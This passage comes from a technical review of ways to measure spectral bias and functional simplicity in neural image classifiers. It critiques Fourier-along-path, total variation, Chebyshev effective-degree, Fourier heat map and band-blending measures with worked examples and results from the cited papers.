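Spectral leakage affects these paths too. The probability of "cat" may be 0 at one end and 1 at the other, which creates a large jump where the ends meet. The simplest example is a straight ramp, f(t) = t for t from 0 to 1. Its Fourier coefficients are

∫₀¹ t exp(−2πikt) dt = i / (2πk)

for every whole number k other than zero. Their sizes fall only as 1/k.

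With 80 samples and a threshold of 0.05, 40% of the ramp's total DFT magnitude is at frequencies above the threshold, counting both positive and negative frequencies. A sudden step from 0 to 1 halfway along the path scores 37%, so the most gradual crossing scores slightly higher than the most abrupt one. A path that climbs steadily to 1 and returns to 0 scores only 4%, because its two ends match.

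Using magnitudes instead of energies makes the problem much worse. Squaring the coefficients first reduces the ramp's share above the threshold from 40% to 3.4%.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describe no correction for the jump, such as fading the samples out towards the ends or subtracting the straight line between the end values. They say the exact threshold does not affect their qualitative results. But a different threshold would not correct for the jump, because a 1/k tail reaches the highest frequency.

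The jump could produce the main CIFAR-10 result by itself. Imagine networks that are completely certain at every photograph and whose probabilities change in a straight line between any two photographs. Suppose their errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, and take 80 samples per path. A same-class path then gets a score of zero if the network gives both images the same label and 40% if it does not. For the lowest and highest accuracies in the experiment, the average shares would be:

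| Test accuracy | Within a class | Between classes |
|---|---|---|
| 89.4% | 8.0% | 39.1% |
| 95.8% | 3.3% | 39.6% |

The more accurate network has a lower share within classes and a slightly higher one between them, although neither network oscillates. Real networks do not behave like this, and the measured differences probably include some actual changes in smoothness. But much of the pattern may arise because a more accurate network gives similar outputs for two cats and different outputs for a cat and a truck.

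The error bars do not resolve this, because they show variation between paths, not between training runs. A stronger test would subtract the straight line from each path before taking the DFT, or compare only paths whose two images the network classifies correctly with similar confidence. Both would take little compute with trained networks.

### Total variation

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, use the same kind of path but avoid Fourier transforms, which they say require a delicate implementation. They add up how far the output moves between neighbouring samples, whether up or down:

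TV = |f(x₂) − f(x₁)| + |f(x₃) − f(x₂)| + … + |f(x_n) − f(x_{n−1})|

This sum is the *total variation* of the output, and they average it over 200 paths of 100 points each. Each path connects two training images with different labels, because the output is often constant between images with the same label.

The test wave rises by 2 and falls by 2 in each cycle, so its total variation is 4 times the number of cycles, as long as the samples are close enough together. For a single wave of fixed amplitude, total variation is therefore proportional to frequency.

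By contrast, the test classifier's output either only rises or only falls along any straight line, so all the steps have the same sign and add up to the difference between the end values. A full crossing from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1 whether the steepness is s = 1 or s = 1,000, because a steeper boundary has a larger slope over a proportionally shorter distance. Total variation therefore shows how often and how far the output reverses direction, but not how sharp a single boundary is.

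That holds for the plain formula, but Teney and colleagues' implementation first subtracts the straight line between the two end values, so that every linear model scores exactly zero. For a ramp, this also removes the effect of the end values. The test classifier's result now rises with steepness towards a limit of 2. On a path of length 20 that crosses the boundary at right angles in the middle, the corrected total variation is 1.21 for s = 1, 1.87 for s = 10 and 1.98 for s = 100. The corrected measure can distinguish a gradual crossing from a fairly steep one, but hardly a steep one from a very steep one.

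The results also depend on the choice of output. For the test classifier's logit, the plain total variation is proportional to s, while the corrected version is zero for every s.

To validate the measure, Teney and colleagues compared it with the Fourier measure from *Neural Redshift*. They trained many networks on Electricity, a tabular data set, and varied a factor inside the tanh activations from 0.1 to 8, with larger factors making a network's function sharper. The two measures were very closely correlated, although the paper gives no correlation coefficient. It reports similar observations for other models and data sets. The comparison supports using total variation to rank networks that differ greatly in complexity, but it is weaker evidence for small differences between image classifiers. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* found that total variation showed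 no consistent trend across CLIP models whose simplicity had been deliberately altered.

Teney and colleagues used the measure to ask when a preference for simple functions is a disadvantage. They trained small, fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), SVHN and CIFAR-10. Some used ReLU activations and others used activation functions optimised for the task. For ordinary classification, the optimised functions helped very little, and accuracy did not correlate with total variation.

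They then trained the network on the same images to output the class as a single number, for example 7 for a picture of a seven. This time the optimised activations clearly improved accuracy, and more accurate networks had higher total variation. Since the images and classes were the same, the way the labels are represented can change how complex the best function is.

The lack of correlation for classification does not directly contradict the findings of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues. Teney and colleagues used only paths between images with different labels, so they could not have detected a network becoming smoother within its classes. The total variations they measured also can't be compared between data sets, because the distances between images differ from one data set to another.

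### Polynomials in place of waves

The newest measure of this kind fits polynomials to the output along each path. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, use Chebyshev polynomials, which begin

T₀(x) = 1, T₁(x) = x, T₂(x) = 2x² − 1

and continue with the rule T_{k+1}(x) = 2x T_k(x) − T_{k−1}(x). They rescale the path to run from x = −1 to x = 1, write the output as a sum of terms c_k T_k(x) up to some highest degree K, and compute the *effective degree*

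ED = Σ k |c_k|

Dividing by Σ |c_k| gives a normalised version. Each coefficient counts in proportion to its degree, so curved outputs score higher than straight ones.

Chebyshev polynomials satisfy T_k(cos θ) = cos kθ, so they are cosine waves in θ. As θ goes from 0 to 2π, cos θ moves from one end of the path to the other and back. A Chebyshev series is therefore a Fourier series for the round trip, which starts and ends at the same image and has no jump. The straight ramp has only two terms, ½T₀ and ½T₁, and its effective degree is 0.5.

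For four simple outputs, the measures give quite different results:

| Output along the path | DFT share above 0.05 | Plain total variation | Total variation after subtracting the line | Effective degree, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight ramp from 0 to 1 | 40% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Step from 0 to 1 halfway | 37% | 1 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Steady climb to 1 and back to 0 | 4% | 2 | 2 | 1.7 |

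Effective degree is the only one of the four measures that ranks the ramp, the bump and the step by how sharply they bend, but its value for the step depends on K. The step has coefficients of size 2/(πk) at odd degrees, so each odd degree adds 2/π and the sum keeps growing as K increases. K also limits which waves the fit can capture. A wave with n cycles on the path needs degrees up to about πn, so K = 10 covers only about three cycles.

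Zhang and colleagues also prove that if the data have a density, a polynomial in many variables keeps its degree along almost every line between two random data points. A wave's frequency, by contrast, is lower along any path that is not parallel to the wave's direction. The theorem concerns the ordinary degree, not the effective degree, which weights each term by its coefficient. That coefficient can be tiny in directions where images hardly differ.

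The experiments compared effective degree with the *generalization gap*, the difference between training and test accuracy. A ResNet18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of settings, three times each. Networks with a lower effective degree tended to have a smaller gap. The correlation was 0.94, stronger than for sharpness, a common measure of how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. The result reported for each measure is the best of several variants, which favours every measure to some extent.

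This result seems to conflict with the earlier one, because about nine in ten randomly chosen pairs of CIFAR-10 images belong to different classes, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found more high frequencies in better networks on paths between classes. The table suggests a possible explanation. If a network's crossings become more gradual, its DFT share can rise slightly while its effective degree falls. The two papers also compare networks by different criteria, and a network with a small generalization gap can still be inaccurate.

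An experiment that changed the networks directly favours the view that simpler crossings help. Zhang and colleagues penalised effective degree in the training loss and fixed the two ends of each path to the true labels. This raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 90.8%, compared with 88.8% for Mixup. Without the fixed labels it still reached 90.0%, so most of the improvement came from the curvature penalty. A larger transformer trained on ImageNet improved by 1.4 percentage points with one training recipe and by 0.6 with a stronger one.

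### Blended images are not photographs

All three measures depend on a network's outputs for blended images. A photograph halfway between a frog and a truck looks like a double exposure, and most training sets contain nothing like it. Blending also lowers the contrast. The midpoint of two unrelated CIFAR-10 images with the typical norm of 55 has a norm of about 39. A network's output might vary rapidly in the middle of a path but not near any real image. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method.

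Mixup is a special case because it trains the network on exactly the images that the method later tests. If a network learned Mixup's targets perfectly, its output would change linearly between images of different classes and stay constant between images of the same class. Measurements on such a network are correct, but they partly describe how well it learned its training task. This may be why Zhang and colleagues had to analyse CLIP models fine-tuned with Mixup separately from those fine-tuned without it, since Mixup shifted both the generalization gap and the scale of the measures.

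Blends of photographs are still more informative than arbitrary inputs. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs at the ends of the paths with static, the correlation between effective degree and the generalization gap weakened slightly. Training with the penalty on these paths gave 87.3% accuracy, no better than the 87.8% without any penalty. The network's behavior between real images evidently matters more for accuracy than its behavior between samples of static.

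### Paths that bend

A curved path through realistic images could avoid blends altogether. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest using generative networks, which create new images and can change one gradually into another. But a bend in the path can itself create high frequencies.

Rahaman and colleagues derive how this happens. Let γ(z) be the image at position z on the path, for z from 0 to 1. The classifier's output along the path is f(γ(z)), also written f∘γ, and its transform at frequency l is

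(2π)⁻ᵈ ∫ f̂(k) P(l, k) dk, with P(l, k) = ∫₀¹ exp(i(k·γ(z) − lz)) dz

The function P depends only on the path. It determines how much of each wave k in the full input space appears at frequency l along the path.

For a straight path between x₀ and x₁, the size of P is |sin(q/2)/(q/2)|, where q = l − k·(x₁ − x₀). It is largest at l = k·(x₁ − x₀), the frequency expected for a slice, but has a tail on each side that falls only as 1/q. These tails are the same effect of the mismatched ends, here derived from the shape of the path.

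On a curved path at high frequencies, the integral for P mostly cancels unless l equals the wave's local frequency, k·γ′(z), at some position z. A path that winds back and forth in pixel space has a large γ′ even if its two ends are close together, so a small k can produce a large l.

Rahaman and colleagues, for example, used flower-shaped curves. A curve with L petals has the radius 1 + ½ sin(2πLz), so its distance from the centre rises and falls L times. The function f(x) = |x| is that distance. It rises at a constant rate along every line away from the centre, but it completes 20 cycles along a flower with 20 petals. Similarly, if a path crosses the boundary of the test classifier 20 times in each direction, the output has a plain total variation of about 40, even though the boundary is a single flat surface.

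Rahaman and colleagues created two-class labels from sine waves with 50 to 400 cycles along such curves. Networks were also more accurate at this task on curves with more petals.

Realistic paths through images can wind in the same way. If a picture of soft vertical stripes that repeat every 4 pixels slides sideways by 32 pixels, every image on the way is equally realistic, but each pixel brightens and darkens eight times. The output of a linear classifier whose weights match the stripes therefore goes through eight cycles, although the classifier's own spectrum contains only the frequency zero. A linear classifier with equal weights at every pixel gives a constant output, because the overall brightness never changes. Comparing two classifiers on the same curved path is therefore not enough to remove the effect of the path, since they may respond to different parts of its motion.

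## Probing with the spatial frequencies of images

The sliding stripes are one of the patterns, called Fourier-basis images, that can be added together to make any picture. A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels is a weighted sum of 1,024 of them. Each has a single image frequency, from the lowest (uniform grey) to the highest (the finest checkerboard). Each is also a direction in the space of images, so researchers can probe a classifier along it. The axes of the resulting plots show the image frequency of the pattern, not the frequencies in the classifier's own Fourier transform.

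### Adding one pattern at a time

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, introduced a probe called the *Fourier heat map*. They scale each pattern U to length one and add it to test images:

x̃ = x + r v U

where r is +1 or −1 at random and v sets the strength. They record the classifier's error rate for each pattern and plot it at the pattern's place in the two-dimensional spectrum, with low image frequencies in the centre. On CIFAR-10 they used v = 4 and 1,000 test images. Applied to each colour channel, this changes a typical pixel value by 0.125. On ImageNet they used v = 15.7, a typical change of 0.07, and the whole validation set.

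An ordinarily trained network made many errors with every pattern except those of the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on noisy images or adversarial examples made far fewer errors with high-frequency patterns, but slightly more with those of the lowest frequencies.

Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with shot noise, a grainy corruption, from 68% to 92%, but lowered it on foggy images from 90% to 72%. Yin and colleagues attributed these opposite effects to the corruptions' spatial frequencies, since shot noise has much of its energy at high frequencies and fog at low ones.

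The heat map does not predict every such result. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. Its heat map improved at low frequencies, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Fog has structure that independent random patterns lack, and a map made by testing one pattern at a time cannot show how a network responds to combinations of patterns.

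Researchers still use the method. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) compares the heat maps of sparse CIFAR-10 networks, in which most weights are zero. The effect of adversarial training also appears in newer models. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) finds that adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP shifts its first-layer filters towards low image frequencies.

### Transforming the gradient

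A heat map for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images takes about half a million runs of the classifier. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) gets a similar result from one backward pass per image. The method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, an array the size of the image, and then takes the gradient's two-dimensional DFT.

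They prove that the DFT of the gradient with respect to the pixels is the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients. An image is the inverse DFT of its coefficients, so by the chain rule, applying the adjoint (the conjugate transpose) of the inverse DFT to the pixel gradient gives the coefficient gradient. With the right scaling, the DFT is unitary, so this adjoint is the DFT itself.

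Krishnamachari and colleagues then square the magnitude of each entry in the transformed gradient, add up the squares at each distance from the centre, and divide each sum by the total over all nonzero frequencies. They average the resulting shares over 1,000 images and call the result the model's *Fourier sensitivity*.

The shares depended strongly on the data. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were most sensitive to high image frequencies, SVHN networks to low ones, and ImageNet networks to a wide range with a peak in the middle. A vision transformer was more sensitive to high frequencies than the convolutional network InceptionV3. Adversarial training moved the peak to low frequencies on every data set. Tests with single-frequency noise agreed with the gradients on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

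Training can also control this sensitivity. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with an added loss term that penalized the share of its sensitivity at middle and high frequencies. The network reached 78.3% accuracy on heavily blurred test images, compared with 18.6% for an ordinary network, but accuracy on clean images fell from 94.9% to 87.1%.

### A rotation of the space of images

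Neither method measures function frequency. To see why, let A be the matrix whose columns are the Fourier-basis images, in their real sine and cosine form. They have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so A can only rotate or reflect the space of images. If c is the list of an image's coefficients, then x = Ac, and the classifier as a function of the coefficients is g(c) = f(Ac). Substituting this into the Fourier transform gives

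ĝ(q) = f̂(Aq), with |Aq| = |q|

Expressing the input in Fourier coefficients instead of pixel values leaves the amplitude and function frequency of every wave in the classifier's spectrum unchanged. It changes only the names of the axes, from "pixel 1, pixel 2" to "coarse stripes, finer stripes", so it does not help separate slow waves from fast ones.

What the new axes do provide is the classifier's slope along each pattern. Averaged over the whole space, as with small Gaussian noise, the squared slope along a pattern U is a moment of the spectrum:

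∫ (U·∇f)² dx = (2π)⁻ᵈ ∫ (k·U)² |f̂(k)|² dk

The classifier's steepness along each pattern depends on function frequency. But Krishnamachari and colleagues divide each pattern's steepness by the total, which removes the overall steepness and leaves only its distribution among the patterns.

The gradient of the test wave always points along u, so the wave's Fourier sensitivity lies entirely at the image frequency of u, whether κ is 1 or 1,000. Likewise, the test classifier's sensitivity lies entirely at the image frequency of w, whatever the steepness s. If u is the uniform image, the wave has no score, because the calculation leaves out the zero frequency.

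The heat map uses a finite step, so its result can depend on κ, but this dependence is not useful. With v = 4, a test wave with κ = 3π completes six cycles over a step along its own pattern, so its output does not change. Raising κ slightly to 3.25π adds half a cycle, which reverses the sign of the output for every image.

The heat map also depends on how much photographs vary in each direction. Suppose images have a standard deviation of 7 along a coarse pattern and 0.1 along a fine one, and two test classifiers each use one of these patterns, with a boundary through the average image. Moving images a step of 4 along the classifier's pattern changes the label of 22% of them for the coarse classifier and 50% for the fine one, although the two classifiers are equally simple and equally steep. An ordinary network's heat map may therefore show few label changes at its centre partly because photographs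 vary so much at low image frequencies that a step of 4 is small by comparison.

### Label waves along single patterns

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues varied image frequency while holding function frequency f fixed at 0.038 cycles per unit. They added label waves along diagonal Fourier-basis images and trained each of the six convolutional networks with patterns from coarse to fine. As measured by noise fitting, the networks learned the wave most readily when the pattern had a low but nonzero image frequency.

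Fridovich-Keil and colleagues leave three explanations open, and say that several effects may combine:

- Theory by Ronen Basri and colleagues predicts that networks learn faster where training examples are denser. Low image frequencies are common in photographs, so a wave along them is in effect better sampled.
- High image frequencies have small magnitudes in photographs.
- Convolutional networks may favour low image frequencies whatever the data.

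A rough calculation suggests that the small magnitudes could account for much of the result. At f = 0.038, the wave's crests are 26 units apart. Amplitudes in natural images fall roughly as one over the image frequency. For CIFAR-10 with standardised pixels, this gives a standard deviation of about 7 units along the diagonal pattern with one cycle in each direction, and about 0.5 along the one with 15. The photographs therefore cover a good part of the wave's cycle along the coarse pattern but very little of it along the fine one, where the amount of label smoothing typically varies by only about a tenth. The labels then contain almost no wave to learn, and nearly constant smoothing gets the same low noise-fitting score as a wave that the network has not learned.

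The same reasoning could explain why the best image frequency was not zero. If the average brightness of photographs has a standard deviation of about 0.12, their coordinate along the uniform image has a standard deviation of about 27 units. Most photographs then spread over about four cycles of the wave. This is twice as many as for the radial wave at f = 0.04, which was near the limit of what some of these networks could learn.

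One could test this by setting f separately for each pattern so that the photographs always cover the same number of cycles. Any preference that remained would need another explanation, perhaps convolution. But convolution isn't necessary for this kind of effect, since the fully connected networks that Karkada and colleagues studied also learned functions sooner along directions in which images vary more.

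### Blending one band at a time

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* uses image frequencies for a more ambitious purpose, to measure how simple a function a large model has learned. It begins with an objection to measures such as total variation, which add up changes in the output. In one dimension, if M_k is the largest size of the k-th derivative, a Taylor expansion limits the change after a step of size ε:

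|Δf| ≤ M₁ε + M₂ε²/2! + M₃ε³/3! + …

A large change in the output could come from a steep linear function or from rapid oscillation, and a small change could come from a simple function or from one with small outputs. For example, the linear function u·x and the rapidly oscillating function 0.1 cos(10 u·x) have the same maximum slope.

The objection holds for plain total variation, the version the paper tests, but is weaker against the implementation by Teney and colleagues, which subtracts the straight line between the end values. The paper's own definition of complexity does not solve the problem either. It multiplies the order of the highest derivative by that derivative's share of the total, but the test wave has derivatives of every order, so there is no highest one.

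In practice, the paper measures something else. It splits images into three bands with a DFT: low (up to 25% of the maximum image frequency), middle (25 to 80%) and high (above 80%). It then takes two images of different classes and blends only one band of the first into the same band of the second, leaving the other bands alone. (The printed formula adds the blend to the complete first image, which would count that band twice.) The sensitivity to a band is the total variation of the logit along this path, divided by the distance between the two images within the band. The measure of simplicity is

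ratio = low-band sensitivity / high-band sensitivity

with a higher ratio taken to mean a simpler function.

To test the ratio, the paper altered three CLIP models in ways that should change their simplicity, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. In the two ResNets, it replaced each ReLU with a version whose corner becomes rounder as a parameter β falls below 1. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, it multiplied the weights of the normalisation layers by a factor γ, where smaller values should give simpler functions.

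| Image encoder | Setting | Low-band sensitivity | High-band sensitivity | Ratio | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | β = 1 | 3.28 | 2.06 | 1.59 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | β = 0.6 | 3.22 | 1.33 | 2.42 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-101 | β = 1 | 4.24 | 7.45 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-101 | β = 0.6 | 4.03 | 3.00 | 1.34 | 0.24 |
| ViT-B/16 | γ = 1.5 | 3.11 | 1.18 | 2.64 | 0.28 |
| ViT-B/16 | γ = 0.9 | 2.55 | 0.77 | 3.31 | 0.32 |

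For ResNet-50, the ratio rose at every step, almost entirely because the model responded less to the high band. Total variation stayed at 0.31 or 0.32 throughout. The paper attributes this to low-frequency sensitivity, which dominates the overall response. This is plausible, since two photographs differ mainly at low image frequencies and an ordinary path between them mostly follows those directions.

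The high-band numbers may be unreliable. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and have to be enlarged to 224 pixels for these CLIP models, which adds no fine detail. If the paper split the images into bands after enlarging them, the high band would contain almost nothing, and dividing by such a small distance would magnify any error. The ratio for ResNet-101 dipped at β = 0.8, which the paper attributes to possible numerical instability.

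### Simplicity or a preference among image features

Contrary to the paper's reasoning, a function of pixel values does not need to vary rapidly to use high image frequencies. The linear checkerboard function has a ratio of zero, while a test wave along a coarse pattern has an infinite ratio, even with κ = 1,000. The ratio directly measures a preference among image features.

In trained networks, that preference may still be related to simplicity. Suppose a faint, fine pattern makes a hidden neuron's input alternate between −a and +a from one position to the next. A linear network that averages neighbouring positions would lose the pattern. After a ReLU, the average is a/2, so a trace survives. With a rounded activation, the trace is proportional to a², which is much smaller when a is small. Smoothing the activations could therefore reduce high-band sensitivity by removing sharp bends from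 the function. The ResNet results fit this account.

Distances between images also link the two kinds of frequency. In the thesis *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 had larger gradients when the training images had more fine detail. Photographs differ little at high image frequencies, so a network that uses those small differences has to be steep. For the test classifier to rise from 0.1 to 0.9 between two images that are 10 units apart along w, s must be 0.44, but if they are only 0.1 apart, it must be 44. This link comes from the data, and the two kinds of frequency are still different variables, since k has one entry for every pixel value, while an image frequency has two, one horizontal and one vertical. One lemma in the thesis nevertheless treats them as the same variable when it uses the size of f̂ over a frequency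 band to limit how much the output changes when that band is removed from an image's spectrum.

The CLIP results give reasons to doubt that the ratio tracks a general property of the function. Before fine-tuning, its value on CIFAR-10 was higher for ResNet-101 than for ResNet-50 (1.12 against 0.82), but afterwards it was much lower (0.57 against 1.59). The ratio also has no fixed relation to robustness. When β fell from 1 to 0.7, the average accuracy of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and two newer test sets rose from 90.7% to 92.1%, but its accuracy under PGD, a standard gradient-based attack, fell from 41.2% to 26.6%. Adversarial training also moves networks towards low image frequencies, but it makes them more robust.

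Subtracting the straight line from each band's path before computing total variation would be a better test of simplicity. A linear logit would then score zero in every band, and the remainder would measure how much the output departs from a straight line as coarse or fine detail changes.

Work from 2026 on image frequencies in vision models mostly supports reading these measurements as preferences among features. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) maps CLIP's gradient in the Fourier basis and finds strong responses well into the middle and high image frequencies. It calls this "spectral bias", although the term usually refers to function frequency. This need not conflict with the high ratios for ViT-B/16, which describe long blends, whereas a gradient describes tiny changes.

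A model that prefers coarse detail may still retain information about finer detail. *Beyond Compression* (Kitessa and Zhao, 2026) tested how well a linear formula could use a model's internal values to recover the share of an image's energy in each of 12 frequency bands. For the larger of two CLIP models on ImageNet, the average correlation was 0.33 after the first layer, 0.71 halfway through and 0.52 at the end. It was still 0.52 after the final projection, which maps the image into the space it shares with captions.

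*Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) shows that the text prompt changes which image frequencies a vision-language model uses. CLIP's logits also depend on text, so the low-to-high ratio for the same image encoder could change with the wording of the captions.
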